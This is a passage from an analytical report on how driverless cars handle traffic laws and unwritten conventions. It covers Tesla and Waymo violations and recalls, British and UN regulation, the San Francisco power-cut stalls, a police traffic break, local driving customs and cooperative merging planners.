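Little of this looks like copying other drivers. People do run red lights, but hardly any wait at one and then drive off while it is still red, and turning into oncoming traffic is not a habit anywhere. Repeated failures at one junction suggest that the software misread something there. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent in December, NHTSA asked Tesla what the car had perceived of the signals and lane markings in each crash, and whether this conflicted with the car's map. By then the agency had received 62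 complaints, up from 44.

Tesla's system relies on the driver to notice a coming violation and prevent it. NHTSA is therefore also examining whether drivers had enough warning. Some complained that the car gave no sign of what it would do, and an attentive driver may have no time to stop a car that suddenly pulls away from a red light. Tesla's answers were due by 23 February 2026, after an extension reported in CBT News' *Tesla gets extension in federal probe of Full Self-Driving violations*.

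Tesla now also runs robotaxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition about roughly 1,000 of them. NHTSA began to review the petition in October. The petitioner supplied three links to videos and reported no crashes. If the allegation is correct, the cars might have been keeping up with traffic, missed the signs, or not known that the school-zone limit was in force, and each of these faults would need a different repair.

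Copied habits have become harder to tell from errors. Tesla's engineers wrote the rolling stop as a rule, with conditions a regulator could read and a setting Tesla could turn off. Since 2024, Full Self-Driving has relied on neural networks trained on recordings of human driving. If such a system learns a bad habit, there may be no list of conditions to inspect.

### Waymo's assertive style

Waymo changed its driving style deliberately. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management there, said in December 2025 that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) collects accounts of the change. In one, a Waymo began to accelerate when a pedestrian had barely cleared the front of the car. In another,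 a Waymo at a four-way stop set off alongside the vehicle next to it instead of waiting its turn.

A regular passenger had avoided taking Waymos downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She was pleased to find that they now coped about as well as an Uber driver. These accounts show that people noticed a difference, but not how often the cars broke the law or whether the new style was more dangerous.

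Ludwick justified the change by saying that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive. The example was a delivery truck blocking a lane beside a double yellow line. Drivers may not cross the line, but they also should not obstruct traffic, as a car waiting behind the truck would. A human driver would go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

Going round the truck is safe only if oncoming drivers are far enough away, and how far is enough depends on how fast they really drive. Suppose the car needs to cover 100 feet on the wrong side of the road at 15 mph, which takes about 4.5 seconds. An oncoming car at 35 mph covers about 230 feet in that time, so it has to be at least 330 feet away when the manoeuvre starts. If drivers on that road usually do 45 mph, the distance rises to 400 feet. A car that assumed everyone else kept to a 35 mph limit would sometimes pull out when it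 shouldn't.

The same reasoning does not cover every violation people have seen. In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign. They pulled it over and spoke through the car's speaker to a Waymo employee, who apologised and promised to look into it. Nothing in the officers' account suggests that the car was avoiding a hazard or obstruction. Ludwick would not comment on individual incidents, so we don't know whether the software detected the sign and made the turn anyway or failed to detect it.

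One San Francisco resident told Bindley that a friend had seen a Waymo roll through a stop, though Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. The resident rolls through stops herself when she judges it safe, and she dislikes waiting behind a Waymo that stops completely in an empty street, but she doesn't entirely trust the car to judge when rolling through is safe.

At the time, California police could not ticket a driverless car. Since July 2026, a state law has let them send the company a notice of noncompliance instead.

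### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be about to cross the road. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo with no human supervisor aboard came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove past the bus's extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had probably been other incidents.

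Waymo found a cause that month. Its cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the problem began with a software release on 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what others would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. The feature and the new prediction method each had a sensible purpose, but together they sometimes made a car move when the law required it to stay stopped.

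Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for a bus. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions. On 2 December, the company's safety board considered evidence that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and still decided on a formal recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said the fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

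Illegal passes continued after the recall, and by late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 in total on its buses' cameras, according to Education Week (2026). One of the later passes had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active, and the assistant wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past the bus. The new software priorities could not prevent this, because the car was acting on the assistant's answer.

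*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, reports that six vehicles passed the bus that morning, including five ordinary passenger vehicles with human drivers. Four passed before the Waymo moved. A car that copied the surrounding traffic would have kept going, but a child stepping into the road needs each driver to stop, even when others don't.

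In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports 19 violations in Austin, fewer than the district itself had counted by January, and six in Atlanta. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time and police don't cite every violation. Also in November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

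Waymo's recall report attributes the original fault behind the school-bus violations to the interaction between its predictions and the priority-vehicle feature, and does not mention a change of style. People noticed both the violations and the assertive style in the autumn of 2025, and in both cases Waymo wanted its cars not to hold others up, but this doesn't show that the style caused the violations. Engineers could test the link by replaying the same bus encounters in simulation with the assertive changes switched on and off.

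### The law in Britain and at the United Nations

In 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked the public directly about programming cars to break rules. Their joint consultation had three questions on the subject:

- Should an automated car be able to mount the pavement to avoid a collision, let an emergency vehicle pass or keep traffic moving?
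- Should it ever be able to exceed the speed limit within the tolerances that police already allow?
- Would it ever be acceptable for a car to "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who did not move faced some chance of injury?

Respondents were most willing to let cars mount the pavement to avoid a collision or make way for an emergency vehicle, and less willing to allow it just to keep traffic moving. They were split on speeding. Most opposed letting cars edge through pedestrians, although a car that can never do this may not get through a crowd.

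A speeding tolerance meant for people can suit machines badly. Police guidance in England and Wales generally allows drivers 10% plus 2 mph above the limit before they face a penalty, so enforcement in a 30 mph zone starts at 35. This is partly to allow for inaccurate speedometers and lapses of attention. A driverless car can hold its speed precisely, so a maker that used the allowance as a target would be turning a margin for error into a higher limit. Letting a car speed briefly is easier to justify when it needs to get out of danger, for example while it finishes overtaking.

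The Commissions' final report in 2022 left ministers to set and publish a standard for how safe the cars must be, and did not list permitted violations. Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. The Act defines travelling legally as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This falls short of requiring perfect compliance, but it does not permit companies to choose which laws to break.

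The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer than they would be without the cars. This standard is higher than matching the average driver, since common driving habits aren't always careful. But the standard doesn't settle what a careful driver would do when two rules conflict. The principles are supposed to help with that, and the Department for Transport collected evidence on them from June to September 2025. At that time, the government planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

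The first UN regulation on automated driving, Regulation No. 157 of 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It requires an active system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it is operating and to avoid causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. These duties rarely conflict on a motorway, but they conflict more often in a city, where a car has to deal with double-parked trucks and crowds on the road.

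### Strict compliance or bounded exceptions

Strict compliance is easy to check. A police officer can see whether a car stopped at a sign, but would need the car's own records to judge whether a rolling stop had met Tesla's conditions. It also keeps the decision with lawmakers. When a company programs its cars to break a rule, its passengers save time while other people, who had no say, bear much of the risk.

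A driver who rolls through stop signs affects the junctions on one commute, but if a company wrongly lets its cars break a traffic law, the harm is more serious because the whole fleet repeats the error until someone notices and updates the software. Cars that obey the law may also improve other drivers' habits at stop signs and on fast roads, as they could at amber lights.

However, a car can't always obey every rule at once. If it waits behind a broken-down truck to avoid crossing a solid line, the drivers behind may go round both vehicles and spend longer on the wrong side of the road, so the car has obeyed the rule but exposed other people to more danger. Similarly, it would be perverse for a car to hit a child rather than mount an empty pavement, if that was the only way to avoid the collision.

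A bounded exception could handle such cases by stating exactly when the car may break a rule. Tesla's rolling stop was bounded, and its conditions were stricter than those many human drivers apply. But clear limits alone don't justify an exception. It should also apply only when obeying the rule would endanger someone, or when the rule conflicts with another duty and the car can't resolve the conflict lawfully.

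By this test, rolling through an empty junction fails, because stopping takes only a few seconds. Driving past a stopped school bus also fails, because the children rely on drivers to stop. Matching the speed of traffic that is well above the limit might pass on some motorways, but a company would need better evidence than Solomon's curve. Crossing the centre line to get round a stationary truck passes if the car has a clear enough view ahead and allows for oncoming drivers who speed.

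Lawmakers can often write such an exception into the law for everyone. The Highway Code already lets drivers in Britain cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle, if necessary and the road is clear. A driverless car that does this breaks no law, and other drivers can know in advance that it may happen. The Code also allows driving on the pavement in an emergency.

New conflicts will still come up before legislators have dealt with them. In those cases, a company could take a proposed exception to the regulator before release, with its conditions, the evidence for it and an estimate of how often the cars would use it. According to Tesla's chronology, the company first met with NHTSA about rolling stops nearly 15 months after releasing the feature to drivers.

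## Unwritten road rules in power cuts, police traffic breaks and new cities

A company can write an exception to a traffic law only for conflicts it has foreseen. Human drivers get through situations they have never studied, such as a crowded junction where the lights have failed, by working out what the others expect and going along with it. A driverless car can have every written rule in its software and still lack this shared understanding. Waymo's cars had this problem twice within a year in the San Francisco area, first in a power cut and then behind a line of police cars.

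### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours they had no notable problems. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

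Sometimes, however, a car at a dark signal sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed. Some cars waited for them at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began clearing its cars off the streets.

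Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. To see how quickly a group like this can fall behind, suppose that all 829 cars are driving at once, 30 assistants are free, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Apart from the number of cars, these figures are invented. The assistants can then answer 60 requests a minute.

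| Driving time between one car's requests | Requests per minute if nobody had to queue | Wait for an assistant | Cars standing still |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes | 40 | almost none | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 79 | 3.3 minutes | 229 |
| 5 minutes | 151 | 8.3 minutes | 529 |

Once the cars need more than 60 answers a minute, the queue grows until the waiting slows requests to 60 a minute. Each car then gets one answer every 13.8 minutes (829 cars divided by 60 answers a minute) and is stopped in the road for any of that time it isn't driving. Doubling the number of requests therefore increases the wait from almost nothing to more than three minutes.

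The size of the fleet matters just as much. With half as many cars, the same 30 assistants could keep up even if each car asked for help after every ten minutes of driving. This fits Waymo's statement that the checks had worked well in smaller outages. A test with a few cars would not have revealed the problem, because each car's request was reasonable and the delay came from hundreds of cars asking at once. Human drivers also hesitate at junctions where the traffic lights are out, but they don't depend on a shared group of assistants.

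The real queue may have been less orderly than the one in the model. Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who responds to the car at the back of such a jam can't get it moving until someone has helped the car at the front. Smith suspected that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests were inadequate, which could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Sorting requests well would mean treating the cars as one system instead of handling each separately.

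### Stopping where others cannot get past

In the affected area, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company classed as needing outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The total is an imperfect measure of the harm, since it includes stops in ordinary congestion and stops caused by other people's erratic driving. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this figure seems to count stops rather than cars.

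Where the cars stopped mattered more. Some halted in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve round them, Fortune (2025) reported. In January, Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). By the time of a city hearing in March, SFCTA could list at least three. Stalled cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

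People had to move 63 cars by hand. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. None of this requires a collision with a Waymo, so the harm would not show up in the crash rates that Waymo compares with the human benchmark.

Developers usually treat stopping as safe when a driverless car can't work out how to continue. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that a car enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. Smith has been pushing for a minimum standard for what counts as one. If a car simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith says, it arguably belongs in Level 3, the category for cars that still need a person ready to take over.

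Stopping is a safe fallback only if other people can get past or don't need to. A car parked at the kerb on a wide street meets that condition, but a car in the only lane or in the middle of a junction does not, even if the driver behind has plenty of time to brake. The risk of crossing a junction also lasts only a few seconds, whereas the harm from blocking it grows for as long as the car stays there. So it would make sense to limit how long a car waits for an answer. After, say, 30 seconds, it could take its turn at low speed if its sensors showed a clear path, or pull over if they didn't. Crossing safely would still depend on other drivers, some of whom may not treat a dead light as a stop sign.

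To reduce how often its cars need to ask for help, Waymo now gets an automatic alert when requests about dead signals rise suddenly, and it can mark an area as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said at the hearing that cars in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent most of the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check when the streets are unusually chaotic. During the power cut, police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions. A car set to treat every dark signal in the area as a four-way stop still needs to detect an officer who is overriding that rule.

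The change also deals with only one reason for stopping in the road. In July 2026, Waymos blocked San Francisco traffic again, this time because they had run out of charge, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026).

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

In a traffic break, police clear a stretch of freeway without closing it. One or more patrol cars join the road with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes, so the traffic behind them slows or stops. This opens an empty stretch ahead, where a crew can remove debris or deal with an accident.

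On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in the Bay Area while it cleared debris. A driverless Waymo reached the stopped cars and began looking for a way round, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. It edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and paused. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. Officers swerved their cars into its path, and it eventually returned to the line. The Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, so the officers were improvising.

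Human drivers can respond correctly to a traffic break even when they don't know what one is. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes meeting one soon after moving to California. Hogan was confused, but saw police cars swerving ahead with their lights on, slowed down and stayed behind them. California's driver handbook describes traffic breaks and warns drivers not to pass the patrol car, so the rule isn't strictly unwritten. But Hogan didn't need the handbook. When police deliberately block every lane, they plainly want drivers to stay back, and the drivers who have already stopped make this even clearer.

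Lewis's account of convention doesn't fit this case well, because a newcomer has no expectation about what drivers usually do in a traffic break. The newcomer works out what the officers want and sees that everyone else has worked out the same thing. Programming a car to do this may be harder than programming it to follow a local habit, because a developer can collect examples of a habit, but in a traffic break the car has to interpret an event it may never have encountered.

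Waymo has not published how the car's software interpreted the scene. A line of stationary vehicles with a gap beside it resembles a street with a double-parked truck, which Waymo wants its cars to drive around. The difference is why the vehicles ahead have stopped. If the software represented the patrol cars only as slow or stationary objects, the car would have had no reason to stay out of the gap.

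People were also relying on the car, the reverse of most cases on the road. Hogan has seen a single officer hold back six lanes, which is possible only because nearly everyone complies. Anyone working on the road ahead assumes that no traffic is coming. If the Waymo had got through, their safety would have depended entirely on how well it detected them.

Here, unlike in the power cut, stopping was a safe fallback. The police were holding everyone else too, so a car that stayed in line got in nobody's way and lost only a few minutes. A simple rule would have been enough: if police cars with flashing lights are moving across the lanes or blocking them, stay behind until they leave or an officer waves the car on. It is hard to write that rule narrowly enough that the car doesn't also stop behind a patrol car parked on the shoulder to issue a ticket.

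### The freeway restriction and the recall

Video of the incident drew more than 3.3 million views, and on 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department's main stated reason was that the cars kept entering active construction zones where people were working. A spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said the traffic break "also contributed", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

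Waymos drove into active construction zones on 18 May. The company then paused its freeway service and filed a recall in June. It resumed the service later in the year, but its cars kept entering work zones. In the new recall documents, Waymo lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. It updated the software on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes. Three days later, three Waymos entered lanes that a construction crew had closed off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

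The regulator singled out a case in which three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates it to 5 November, the day before the traffic break. Either that was a separate event from the one on 9 November, or one of the dates is wrong.

By 17 November, Waymo had stopped driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them (the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), although California's order applied only within the state. It kept testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To resume service in California, it must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of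 troubling incidents* (2026).

On 19 November, Waymo filed the two recalls that cover its whole fleet. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes one as addressing closed freeway lanes and the other as addressing junctions where an officer directs traffic. Neither description mentions a traffic break. The closed-lane recall had no permanent remedy yet, so Waymo kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

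The recall over hand signals followed a collision. A Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A human driver told to wait knows that the order still holds when a bus passes between them and the officer, but a car that responds only to what it can detect at that moment may treat the order as having ended. Waymo finished updating its software to fix this fault on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

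These faults need different repairs. Cones and closure signs are physical markers of written rules, and a developer can train a car to recognise them and test whether it does. For a hand signal, the car also has to remember an instruction. In a traffic break, it has to recognise an instruction that officers give by how they drive. Proof that Waymo's cars now handle cones correctly would therefore be only weak evidence that they would stay behind a moving line of patrol cars, so the state was right to ask about emergency vehicles separately.

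### Driving in a new place

Power cuts and traffic breaks are rare, but a car new to a city can meet unfamiliar habits at every junction. Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by November 2026, and its cars kept encountering situations they had no set response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

In Pittsburgh, when a light turns green, the first driver waiting to turn left often turns before the oncoming traffic has started, and the first oncoming driver lets them go. People call this the Pittsburgh left. It is useful on streets with one lane each way, where a car waiting to turn would otherwise hold up everyone behind it. It is also illegal, because a driver turning left has to yield to oncoming traffic. It is a convention because each driver's choice depends on what they expect of the other. A driver who turns without being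 sure that the oncoming car will wait risks a crash.

A driverless car turning left can ignore this convention and wait for a gap, though this takes longer and may annoy the drivers behind. If it is the first oncoming car, setting off promptly on green could take it into the path of someone turning left who expected it to hold back.

The car can protect itself against a Pittsburgh left with little delay by starting gently. If it accelerates at 5 feet per second squared, it moves only 10 feet in the first two seconds, and it can then stop within about 5 feet once the brakes are on. It can carry on if the oncoming driver stays put and stop if they turn. Its predictions have to allow for other drivers making a Pittsburgh left, but it doesn't have to make one itself.

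Yielding habits also vary between cities. In Wuhan, where the Chinese company Baidu runs a large robotaxi service, Apollo Go, residents complained in 2024 that the cars yielded too readily and held up traffic. In dense city traffic, people often join a lane by moving into a small gap and relying on the driver behind to adjust. A car that brakes for each of them will keep falling back, and the drivers behind it will start to look for ways round. The complaints are evidence that the cars frustrated people, but not that they caused more crashes. A following distance that works well in one city can lead drivers in another to cut in constantly. Setting it properly depends on predicting which drivers will yield, which is also the main problem in merging.

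Waymo has begun the same process abroad. In 2025 it took cars to Tokyo, where drivers from a local taxi company, Nihon Kotsu, drove them manually to collect data. When it announced the move, it presented left-hand traffic and a dense city as the main things its system had to adapt to. In October 2025 it announced plans for London, where people also drive on the left. Waymo says it runs the same core software in each new city, checks its performance against an established baseline and refines it where local conditions differ. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo also uses closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads as it expands.

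Driving on the left is probably one of the easier changes, because the law is clear and everyone obeys it. Signals between drivers are harder. British drivers often flash their headlights to mean "you go first", although The Highway Code allows flashing only to let others know you are there and warns drivers not to treat a flash as an invitation to go. In Japan, drivers commonly switch on their hazard lights briefly to thank someone for letting them in. A car trained in America could take this as a warning and brake unnecessarily.

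### Adapting a plan to the local driving code

One way to prepare a car for a new place is to give it the local rulebook. Boyi Li and colleagues proposed a system for this, LLaDA, in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024). It uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to revise a driving plan, and the model needs no extra training for each place.

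LLaDA starts with a plan in words, such as "turn right at the junction", along with a description of the current situation and the local driver's handbook. The language model picks out keywords from the plan and the situation, and the system searches the handbook for passages that contain them. The model then extracts the rules that apply and rewrites the plan to follow them. If turning right on red is legal where the system was developed but not in the new city, the revised plan would be to wait for green. A human driver can read the revised plan as advice. In a driverless car, a motion planner turns it into a path and a speed.

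Li and colleagues tested both uses. In a user study, participants found LLaDA's instructions useful for making sense of unexpected situations on the road. For motion planning, the researchers used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston, where people drive on the right, and Singapore, where they drive on the left. LLaDA did better than the planners they compared it with on all their measures. However, the other cars in a recording don't react to the planner's decisions, so the test could not show whether a revised plan would surprise the driver behind.

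A handbook also contains the law and official advice, which may differ from what people do. Pennsylvania's rules would rightly stop LLaDA from making a Pittsburgh left, but they would not prepare the car for an oncoming driver who makes one. The language model's general training might have covered this habit, but a developer could not rely on that for a less famous one.

The method should work better for a traffic break, because California's handbook covers it. But LLaDA would find the right passage only if the description of the scene made clear that police were holding back the traffic. A description such as "several stationary vehicles ahead, gap on the right" would lead it to the rules on overtaking. The hard part for the Waymo on Interstate 280 may have been recognising the traffic break, which a rulebook doesn't help with.

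### Training on local driving

A developer can instead change the planner itself through fine-tuning, which means training an existing neural network further on a smaller, more specific set of data. The network has already learned general driving from a large collection of recordings. Further training on recordings from one region brings its choices closer to those of local drivers, and this takes far less data than starting again. The developer has to stop before the network loses useful skills that the local recordings don't cover. Ullrich and colleagues proposed a two-stage form of fine-tuning for regional adaptation in 2025.

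Fine-tuning can teach a network conventions that no handbook contains. If oncoming drivers in the Pittsburgh recordings usually pause when the light turns green, the network can learn to pause too, even if nobody has named the habit. It should also learn how small a gap people in Wuhan will accept.

But the network learns what drivers did, not why they did it. The recordings would also contain left turns made ahead of oncoming traffic, rolling stops and some red-light running. A developer can remove the clearest violations from the data, but then the network has fewer examples of behaviour it needs to predict in other drivers. It is better to train the part that predicts other drivers on all the recordings, and the part that chooses the car's own actions only on selected examples. This is harder when a single network does both.

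Recordings can also miss rare events. A month of recordings from one city may include thousands of left turns but no traffic breaks or power cuts. A developer would need to write rules for those events, stage them on a test track or simulate them.

To show that the adapted car is safer, a developer would need to test it and the original car in the same local situations, with other road users who respond to them. Matching local drivers more closely is not enough, whichever method the developer uses. The developer should also repeat the tests in the old city, because a car that learned to expect a Pittsburgh left everywhere would hesitate at green lights where nobody was going to turn.

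### Deciding which habits to adopt

Experts interviewed in 2025 objected that adaptation can reinforce unsafe habits. As with amber lights, drivers learn from the cars around them, so a large fleet makes a bad habit look more common by copying it and rarer by avoiding it.

The objection is strongest for habits that mainly save time, such as illegal ones that a car has no safety reason to copy, and weaker for habits that other people rely on. If a car refused on principle to allow for the Pittsburgh left, the person turning would bear much of the risk, and causing crashes would be a bad way to change how people drive. A car can limit how much it encourages the habit by giving way only once the other driver has started to turn. If it always waited on green, drivers would soon learn that they could turn in front of any driverless car.

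A developer could start by including every common habit in the car's predictions, however dangerous or illegal, since expecting a driver to run a red light doesn't encourage anyone to run one. Before the car follows a habit itself, the developer should ask who would be at risk if it didn't. If nobody would be, the car should keep to the law and the safer practice. If someone is relying on the habit, the developer should first look for a way to protect them without joining in, such as a gentler start. The car should adopt the habit only if there is no such way. If that means breaking a law, the exception needs the same limits and regulatory review as any other.

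| Practice | What the car should expect from others | What the car should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking turns at a dark signal | Most drivers stop, but some don't | Take its turn when the path is clear, and avoid waiting in the junction |
| Staying behind a traffic break | Everyone holds back | Hold back |
| Pittsburgh left | An oncoming driver may turn first | Start gently on green, and yield before making a left turn itself |
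| Flashing headlights in Britain | The other driver may be offering to wait | Go only if that driver is visibly giving way, and don't flash to invite others |

Sometimes a car can't tell whether a convention applies, because it is near the edge of the city or the other driver may be a visitor. It should then prefer an action that is safe either way. Starting gently on green protects an oncoming driver who makes the Pittsburgh left, and the car loses a second or two if that driver waits. Turning left first is safe only if the oncoming driver knows the custom.

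## Merging into dense traffic: planning for drivers who react

A car waiting to join a busy road may never get a big enough gap if traffic is dense. Suppose cars on a freeway are doing 60 mph with 130 feet between them, or about a second and a half of driving. A 15-foot car that must keep one second of clear road in front and another behind needs 191 feet. A driver who slowed by 5 mph would open up the missing 61 feet in about eight seconds, but many drivers do this only when they see someone trying to get in.

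A test car had this problem near Washington in 2014. Raj Rajkumar, who co-directed a self-driving laboratory for General Motors and Carnegie Mellon University, had offered members of Congress rides in a Cadillac. According to a 2015 account in Claims Journal, the car drove perfectly until it had to join Interstate 395 and cross three lanes within 150 yards, which takes less than seven seconds at 45 mph. Its sensors detected the traffic on every side, but its software could not rely on drivers to make room, so the person supervising took over.

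### The freezing robot

Many planning programs predict where each nearby person or vehicle will go, then look for a path that avoids them all. These programs treat people and vehicles as moving obstacles whose paths don't depend on what the robot does. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how this kind of planner runs into what they called the freezing robot problem in a dense crowd. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classes every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements.

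One cause is that predictions become less certain further ahead. A pedestrian's position two seconds from now could be anywhere in a fairly large area, and in a crowd these areas overlap until they cover every route. Better predictions would shrink the areas, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem. A tightly packed crowd may have no opening wide enough for a robot until the robot approaches and people step aside. A planner that doesn't allow for this cooperation will still choose a long detour or stay where it is.

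Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, 2013). A wheeled robot had to travel six metres through the customers. The team compared three planners that predicted people's paths with a simpler reactive planner and with people steering the robot by remote control. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, and the planners received the positions of the five most likely to collide with the robot. The team completed 488 runs over about three months.

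The non-cooperative planner predicted each person's path separately. The two cooperative planners used a joint model, which gives a probability to a whole set of paths, one for each person and one for the robot. For each pair at each moment, the model multiplies that probability by

1 − α × exp(−d / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α sets how strongly the model discourages close approaches. The robot finds the most probable set of paths and takes the next step of its own. Since everyone's path is part of the same calculation, the solution can have a person move over slightly while the robot moves over too.

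An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The team counted those runs as unsafe.

| Planner | How it predicted people | Runs | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-cooperative | Separately, with several possible destinations | 126 | 63% |
| Basic cooperative | Jointly, with one destination each | 89 | 28% |
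| Extended cooperative | Jointly, with several possible destinations | 108 | 19% |

The basic cooperative planner had a cruder model of where each person was heading than the non-cooperative planner, but less than half its rate of unsafe runs. Allowing for cooperation therefore seems to have mattered more than predicting individuals well. When the non-cooperative planner found no path through the crowd, it crept along the walls, which was worse than freezing because the robot's steering was too imprecise to avoid collisions there. The reactive planner, which slowed or stopped for anyone in its way, had no unsafe runs, but it could not get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, the planners that predicted paths all failed consistently.

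The trials depended on people noticing the robot. Customers hardly saw the first version in a crowd, so the team enlarged it to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat. An operator also stayed within a few metres, which Trautman and colleagues think probably influenced the crowd. A slow robot can also fail more often than would be tolerable on a freeway.

### When an attempt is worth making

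Whether a car should try to merge depends on how willing local drivers are to make room. Let p be the chance that the driver behind the gap yields. Suppose we assign invented penalties of 0 for a successful merge, 1 for waiting, and 5 for a failed attempt, in which the car has to brake and drop back. The expected penalty for an attempt is then 5 × (1 − p), which is lower than the penalty for waiting only if p is above 0.8.

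| City | Chance that a driver yields | Expected cost of attempting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | Attempt |
| Second | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1 | Wait |

If a developer tuned the car in the first city and moved it to the second unchanged, each merge would carry, on average, twice the penalty of waiting. If the developer pooled data from both cities equally, p would be 0.75 and the car would wait everywhere, which is needlessly slow in the first city. The threshold also depends on the penalty for failure. If a failed attempt meant a crash with a penalty of 1,000, the car should go only when p is above 0.999.

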